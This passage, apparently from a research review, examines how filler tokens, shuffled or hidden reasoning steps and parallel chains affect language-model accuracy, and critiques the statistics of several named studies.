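Part of it might be a different kind of interference, because the model also predicts the next token at every filler position, which could take up room it would otherwise use for the question. Random numbers are hard to predict the first time but easy after ten examples with the same sequence. Brauer and colleagues found a related effect on sums with one fact, where scrambled counting or letters helped about 10 points less than the usual order. This idea is untested, and it doesn't explain why random numbers would do better than plain counting once there are examples.

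Training didn't give Qwen3-235B a lasting benefit from filler either. Baherwani and colleagues trained it to imitate filler sequences from Claude Opus 4.5, but this improved its accuracy equally with and without filler. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, its accuracy on 10,000 problems was 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler, a difference well within sampling error.

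#### Swapping states by layer

Baherwani and colleagues tested where in Qwen3-235B the kind of filler makes a difference. They used the variable-counting task, on which animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers helped little. They ran the model with Fibonacci filler, but at one layer replaced the states of the whole filler region with those from a run with animal names. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap this closed.

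| Layer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gap closed | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. But the result at layer 0 is almost inevitable, because the state there contains little more than the token itself. The swap is therefore nearly the same as putting animal names into the prompt.

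A swap at layer 30 still closes the whole gap, so nothing the answer position read from the filler before then was essential. A swap at layer 70 does nothing, because the answer position has already read the useful information by then. That reading therefore seems to happen roughly between layers 30 and 70. The slightly negative figures after layer 70 could easily be chance.

Replacing the state at a single filler position had no meaningful effect, so the benefit depends on many positions. The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. This could be a sign of communication between the positions, since early filler can influence later filler through attention but not the other way round. It could also mean that the text just after the question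 affects how the model responds to the question.

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the average state over the filler. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. At layer 75, the probes were right 70% of the time with animal names as filler and 55% with Fibonacci numbers. A probe on runs without filler was right 56% of the time. All the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of about 150 problems, which would make each uncertain by about four points.

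Averaging across positions hides whether they hold different results, so the probes can't distinguish separate computations from many copies of the same one. The probes also don't show that the model uses the information they find. Since animal names and Fibonacci numbers take up the same number of positions, the experiments on this task mainly explain why one filler works better than another, rather than why extra positions help at all.

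### Blocking what the filler can read

Attention masking tests more directly whether filler positions need information from each other or from the question. Baherwani and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-235B on 1,000 multiplication problems, with counting as filler and no solved examples. In each test, they blocked the filler positions from attending to one part of the prompt but let the answer position attend to everything.

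| Filler can't read | No filler | Filler, nothing blocked | Filler, with the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other filler positions | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
| The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| The general instructions | 40.2% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| Anything before the filler | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |

Blocking filler positions from each other lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1%. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler tokens may build on one another, which would support the communication account. But the 2.7-point drop is well within the range of chance, because the standard error of the difference between two independent runs of 1,000 problems is about 2.2 points when accuracy is near 50%.

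The runs used the same problems, which can reduce the error. If the answers to fewer than about 190 of the 1,000 problems had switched between right and wrong, the drop would be statistically significant. But the model chose its answers with some randomness, so many answers might switch even without a block.

The four runs in the column with nothing blocked give a better idea of the noise. They had the same setup, yet their accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 50.8%, and this 3.6-point range is larger than the supposed effect of the block. The blocked run was only 1.2 points below their average of 49.3%. Even if the drop is real, about 6 of the 9 points gained from filler remained when the filler positions couldn't read each other.

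The same problem affects their tests with random numbers and ten solved examples. Blocking the general instructions lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, more than the 1.5-point drop from blocking the solved examples, which Baherwani and colleagues say did the most harm. Blocking everything before the filler, including the examples and the instructions, raised accuracy by 2.0 points. Differences this small and inconsistent don't show which route produces the benefit.

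The gain from filler that couldn't read anything before it is more reliable. Accuracy with this filler was 48.8%, 7 points higher than without filler and about three standard errors from no gain. In the separate test described earlier, the gain with the same block was smaller and could be chance on its own. But the log probability of the correct answer, a finer measure, rose in that test by 0.63 with ordinary filler and by 0.64 with blocked filler. If these are natural logarithms, the probability nearly doubled in both cases.

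The absolute scores in the two sets of tests aren't comparable, so each blocked run needs a comparison from its own set. Without filler or solved examples, the model scored 57.3% in one set and 40% to 42% in the other, although the task was nominally the same. The way a model is run can change its score substantially. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication when the researchers ran it themselves and 99.3% through an online service.

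When everything before the filler is blocked, the filler's states are practically the same for every problem. The gain therefore can't come from filler positions passing on results or from calculations the model moved there to avoid interference. Extra capacity at those positions doesn't explain it either.

The benefit must arise at the later positions, which can attend to both the question and the filler. The filler might change how these positions divide their attention, as in the mechanism Shi and colleagues propose, or the benefit might come from their greater distance from the question. The filler might also make the model more likely to reply with a number, which would raise the correct answer's probability without improving the multiplication.

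The same explanation can't account for everything in DeepSeek V3, because transplanting filler states from another problem moved its answers towards that problem's answer. Its filler must therefore hold information about the particular question. Blocking the filler dots from attending to the question would show how much of the 30-point gain on equations depends on that information. Blocking them only from attending to each other would show whether they pass results along the chain or each work through it separately.

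## Shuffling, cutting and hiding the steps of written reasoning

Replacing a chain of thought with filler tokens removes its content but keeps its token positions. Researchers can also keep the content and change how the steps relate to each other by reordering them, replacing one, or hiding earlier steps from the model while it generates later ones.

### Shuffling a finished chain

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write out its reasoning on a question. They shuffled either the sentences of that text or blocks of consecutive words, keeping the order within each sentence or block. They then put the shuffled text into the context of a second model, sometimes a copy of the first, and asked it for the final answer.

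They did this with eight pairings of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The table gives percentage accuracy for one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and MATH-Hard, a set of mathematics problems without answer options.

| Reasoning supplied | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Blocks of eight words shuffled | 83.1 | 70.2 |
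| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| Unchanged | 84.2 | 72.3 |

Shuffling the sentences lowered this pairing's MMLU-Pro score by less than one point, and no pairing lost more than 2.7 points. This is expected because a finished chain such as "Tungsten is 74. Carbon is 6. The sum is 80." contains the answer in any order. The experiment tests how a model reads completed reasoning, not how the first model produced it.

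More surprisingly, shuffling all the words kept 57% of the gain on MMLU-Pro and 41% on MATH-Hard. Shuffling blocks of three words instead would keep "Tungsten is 74" together but could separate "The sum is" from "80". On MMLU-Pro, this recovered 63% of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences. On mathematics, some pairings needed blocks of five words to recover half of that difference.

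He and colleagues found that shuffling the tokens of a chain did as much harm as removing it. This is compatible with Wang and Wei's result, because they moved whole words, and a token is often only a piece of a word or number. The competition problems that He and colleagues used may also depend more on exact expressions.

Wang and Wei checked whether the second model was copying the answer from the chain. Deleting sentences such as "the answer is C" made almost no difference. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time. But these controls leave the intermediate results in place. If a chain works out that a pressure is 3 atmospheres and only one option has that value, the model hardly needs the sentence that names the option.

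Another control, more relevant to the interference account, used Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of about the same length as the reasoning. These gave almost no gain, so neither the number of positions nor related vocabulary explains the benefit of the reasoning text. However, the passages might have distracted the model, and it had not been trained to use their positions for computation.

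Wang and Wei transplanted internal states from a run with three-word blocks into a run with shuffled words. Transplants in layers 4 to 12 restored most of the difference in the model's preference for the correct answer. The second and third words of each block mattered much more than the first. From those words, the model can attend to a preceding neighbour from the original text, as from "74" to "Tungsten". Some of the benefit therefore seems to depend on attention between nearby positions, even in a scrambled chain.

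### Changing a sentence while the model is writing

To learn whether later steps use earlier ones, researchers have to change the earlier steps before the model writes the later ones. In the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on multiplication, changing a carry usually changed the answer to match. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with whole sentences in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The paper used ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one wrong chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

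They measured the importance of each sentence in three steps:

1. They let the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence, and recorded the final answers.
2. They let it continue 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it usually wrote something else there.
3. They discarded the continuations in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, and measured how far the two distributions of final answers differed.

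One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four binary digits for each of the five digits and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. A sentence such as "Wait, I should check the first digit" could score very high on this measure even though it contains no calculation.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt were more important, on average, than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But when an older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, calculations change the answer most. These rankings are compatible because the answer depends on the calculation, but once the model has settled on a plan, it will usually reach that calculation whatever the next sentence is.

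So what a model writes at one step affects later steps, as the communication account requires. But a plan passes on a decision about what to do, which is different from passing on a number like 74 or 80. A plan could also help by giving each later sentence its own part of the work, as the interference account describes.

Bogdan and colleagues then looked for these effects inside the model. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. In a separate test, they blocked attention to one sentence in every layer and head and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The table shows how well the measures agree.

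| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How narrowly each head concentrates, in one half of the problems and the other | 0.67 |
| Which sentences two receiver heads attend to | 0.60 (0.45 for random heads) |
| Attention a sentence gets from receiver heads, and its effect on later sentences when resampled | 0.22 |
| Effect of one sentence on another, by blocking and by resampling | 0.20 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

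The heads therefore behave fairly consistently, but their attention is only a weak guide to which sentences matter. Bogdan and colleagues consider the last two correlations substantial, because resampling is noisy and also includes indirect effects through the sentences in between. Still, at a correlation of 0.20, the two methods rank most links differently. The correlations also only compare one measure of influence with another. They don't measure how many correct answers the model would lose if attention between its steps were blocked.

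The sample is also small, with 20 chains from one model, and the researchers chose problems where a single sentence could change the outcome most. Most sentences probably matter less on problems that a model nearly always solves.

Blocking a sentence may have little effect because the model can find the same information elsewhere. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) found such parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B. The model had to reason about invented creatures, concluding for example that Max is bright because Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses and tumpuses are bright. Several attention heads wrote the answer into the residual stream at the same time. They took it from the solved examples, the question and the chain the model had just written, in proportions that varied from step to step.

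### Links between steps in correct and wrong chains

If later steps need earlier ones, chains that go wrong might have weaker links between their steps. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared correct and wrong chains for the same problems. For each pair of words, they multiplied the attention from the later word to the earlier one by how strongly that attention affected the prediction of the later word. To measure the link between two steps, they averaged these scores over all pairs with one word in each step.

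In wrong chains, the early layers drew mostly on the current step and its neighbours, and little on the question or the first steps. In the deep layers, the influence of the reasoning faded faster, so the final summary depended mainly on itself and the last few steps.

These are correlations. Weak links may cause errors, but a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may also stop using its earlier work. Or some attempts may take a more confusing approach that both weakens the links and leads to a wrong answer.

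Xu and colleagues then strengthened the links. In the early layers, their method raises attention to the question or earlier reasoning whenever it falls below a minimum. In the deep layers, it averages the vectors that attention reads from one step and adds a small fraction of the result to the first token of the next step. Accuracy rose in all 36 combinations of model setting and test, by 0.3 to 11.8 points. A 32-billion-parameter model gained the most, rising from 54.9% to 66.7% on the 2025 AIME contest, but it gained only 1.9 points on the 2024 contest.

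The method requires about 35% more computation. Over the two contests, it raised this model's accuracy from 63.8% to 70.6%, while using the same extra computation for longer chains gave 65.0%. The researchers also sorted 60 corrected errors by hand. In 72% of them, the model had failed to carry a calculated value forward or had dropped a premise. The method rarely corrected conceptual errors.

This is better evidence that steps pass information to each other than the comparison of correct and wrong chains, because the researchers changed the links directly. They call the causal connection suggestive, not proved. The method might help for some reason other than the faults they diagnosed. Pushing more earlier information into more layers was also not always better. On the 2025 contest, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% when the method acted on a quarter of the layers at each end,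 64.0% with a third and 62.3% with half.

### Hiding old steps and keeping summaries

Old steps have their own positions, but attention might still copy abandoned attempts and outdated values into the vector at the current position, where they could interfere with the current step. If the interference account is right, hiding old steps should help.

Several systems hide finished reasoning steps, mainly to save memory. The model condenses each step after finishing it, and from then on can read the condensed version but not the original. This leaves the model with less information for later steps, but also with less to distract it. If accuracy falls, the loss of information hurt more than the reduced distraction helped.

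Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, cite this kind of distraction as one reason for their design. They trained models to alternate between scratch work and a short statement of its outcome. In the training data, a piece of scratch work averages 689 tokens and the statement of its outcome averages 103.

*HybridThinker* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses memory tokens instead of written summaries. After each step, the model processes the same nine special tokens and stores information about the step in their internal states. The full step stays visible for the next three steps and is then hidden. An earlier method, LightThinker, also uses memory tokens but hides each step immediately.

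In *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own summaries in words, as in the system of Sarwar and colleagues. The training data has about 1,150 tokens per block of reasoning and 194 per summary.

| System and model | Test | Everything visible | Old steps hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Thoughts, Llama-Nemotron-8B | Average of seven mathematics tests | 73.6% | 67.2% |
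| LightThinker, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of four reasoning tests | 68.8% | 62.9% |
| HybridThinker, Qwen2.5-7B | The same four | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| HybridThinker, Llama 3.1 8B | The same four | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| MEMENTO, Qwen3-32B | AIME 2026 | 75.2% | 72.6% |

None of these systems does better on average than a model that can see everything. With Structured Thoughts, accuracy fell on all seven tests. It fell most on AIME 2024, from 63.3% to 46.7%, a loss of five of its 30 problems. Sarwar and colleagues attribute the losses partly to their data. They had cut the chains at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which can split a step in the middle. The model that wrote the summaries also sometimes missed the conclusion, and the reasoning model can't recover what a summary left out once the scratch work is hidden.

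Some errors show exactly which information was lost. In one problem, each carnival ride needs two tickets at $2 each, so a ride costs $4. LightThinker calculated this correctly but later used $8 as the price of a ride. It therefore answered that a $30 pass for nine rides saves $42, when the correct answer is $6.

#### How much has to pass between steps

Most problems seem to need much less than the full text. The summaries in Structured Thoughts and MEMENTO are about a sixth as long as the work they replace. HybridThinker with Qwen2.5-7B averaged 60.9% accuracy with one memory token per step and 68.8% with nine, the same as with full visibility. Using more than nine lowered accuracy.

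Nine tokens can hold far more information than nine words, however, because later steps use the tokens' internal states at every layer. Like filler, the memory tokens have the same text for every problem, so everything they pass on is in those states. Tokens with uninformative text can therefore carry results between steps, at least after training and when a written step has already produced the results.

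Written summaries can also carry information that their words don't mention, because the model writes each summary while it can still read the full block, and details from the block can remain in the summary's internal states. When Kontonis and colleagues recomputed these states from the summaries alone, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 15 percentage points. They could also recover information from the original states that was missing from the text. The drop may be partly due to the model having learned to use states computed with the blocks available. Even so, the length of a summary greatly understates how much information later steps receive.

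Recent steps seem to need more detail than distant ones. HybridThinker averaged 64.5% when each full step stayed visible only for the next step, and 68.8% when it stayed visible for the next three. Accuracy on some tests barely depends on distant text. Another method, H₂O, keeps at most 1,024 tokens, chosen by how recent they are and how much attention they receive, and discards the rest without summarising it. With H₂O, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy stayed at 91% on school mathematics but fell from 37% to 20% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions that require much longer chains.

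MEMENTO's losses also shrink with model size. Over five groups of tests, hiding the blocks lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score by 6.3 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 3.5. Reinforcement learning with the blocks hidden reduced the loss further. Part of the harm in these systems therefore depends on how well a model writes and uses its summaries, rather than on a fixed amount of information that reasoning needs.

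#### Whether hiding ever helps

HybridThinker comes closest to the result that the interference account might predict. Average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.1% when full steps stayed visible for more than three further steps, and to 65.6% when they stayed visible even longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the old steps become redundant or even noisy.

But the ordinary model, which keeps every old step visible and has no memory tokens, also scored 68.8%, so visible old steps can't be harmful by themselves. More likely, when full steps are easy to read during training, the model learns to rely on them and doesn't learn to use its memory tokens well. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained a version for the usual period with the full steps always visible. It scored 66.9% and kept going back to the question instead of building on its earlier work.

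The averages for Qwen2.5-7B are equal, but results also differ widely between tests. With HybridThinker, accuracy rose from 37.4% to 48.0% on GPQA and fell from 81.0% to 73.1% on a set of varied reasoning tasks. The gain on GPQA might mean that shorter contexts help on very long problems. It might also come from the limit of 10,240 tokens per answer, which HybridThinker reaches less often because it writes shorter chains. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on GPQA rose by only half a point.

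Hiding old steps can clearly help when the context would otherwise be too small. PENCIL, an earlier system that Sarwar and colleagues describe, deletes the work on each subproblem once it has the answer. With this method, a model with only 25 million parameters and a 2,048-token context solved a well-known logic puzzle almost perfectly. The benefit comes from saving space, so it would occur even if old steps didn't interfere with new ones.

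Sarwar and colleagues also ran a control that resembles filler, training a model on the same chains with every word of the summaries replaced by a mask symbol and the scratch work left visible. Average accuracy was 71.0% after training on the original chains, 72.2% with the blank summaries and 73.6% with the real ones, so about half of the gain didn't depend on what the summaries said. The blank tokens may have given the model room for useful computation, or the model may have benefited from the division into steps. The differences are small, though, and one AIME problem changes the average by half a point.

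A more specific test of interference would hide only steps that the rest of the chain doesn't need, such as an abandoned attempt. Later steps would lose no useful information, so any gain would have to come from the model having less text to attend to.

### One long chain or several short ones

A more drastic way to cut communication between steps is to replace one long chain with several shorter, independent ones. The model writes eight chains of 2,000 tokens instead of one of 16,000, then takes a vote on the answer. Information can still pass between steps within each chain, so the comparison measures how much the model gains from building on earlier work beyond 2,000 tokens.

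He and colleagues' proofs imply that a chain for a strictly serial problem can't be split up like this without limit. If a problem needs eight dependent steps and each chain has room for four, more chains won't supply the missing steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) tested whether models could tell if two points in a network are connected, and found that one long chain used tokens far more efficiently than many short ones. Once chains were long enough, however, adding more chains became the better use of tokens.

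Results on ordinary tests conflict. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens per question on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Repeatedly refining one answer beat voting among independent chains at every budget, by 6.6 to 8.9 points. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite, that with 16,000 tokens, independent chains were about 22% more accurate than one method of prolonging a single chain and 47% more accurate than another.

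The results could conflict because the two comparisons lengthened the chain in different ways. In the first, the model used the extra tokens to revise earlier answers, which gave each round something specific to work on. In the second, forcing the model to continue often reduced its accuracy, which widened the independent chains' lead. The independent chains also beat the model's normal reasoning, without forced extension, but by a smaller margin of 10.1%.

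Neither result is a clean test of the two accounts. A vote averages out errors, which helps even if no chain suffers from interference. One long chain can use earlier results, but it can also repeat an early mistake. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that accuracy depended substantially on how a fixed budget was split between the number of chains and their length. The majority answer also tended to settle early, on average after 31% of the length of the longest chain, so many of the later tokens did not change it.

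Some systems combine the two methods. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 16 independent threads on competitive programming problems. Within each thread, the model wrote a solution, checked it and revised it for up to 16 rounds, passing only the latest attempt and one critique of it to the next round. The final choice was correct as often as at least one of 16 ordinary attempts would be, but the system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem.

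Passing on work could do harm here too, because a mistaken critique could lead the model to spoil a correct solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the system choose the solution from the earlier round when two received equally good verdicts.
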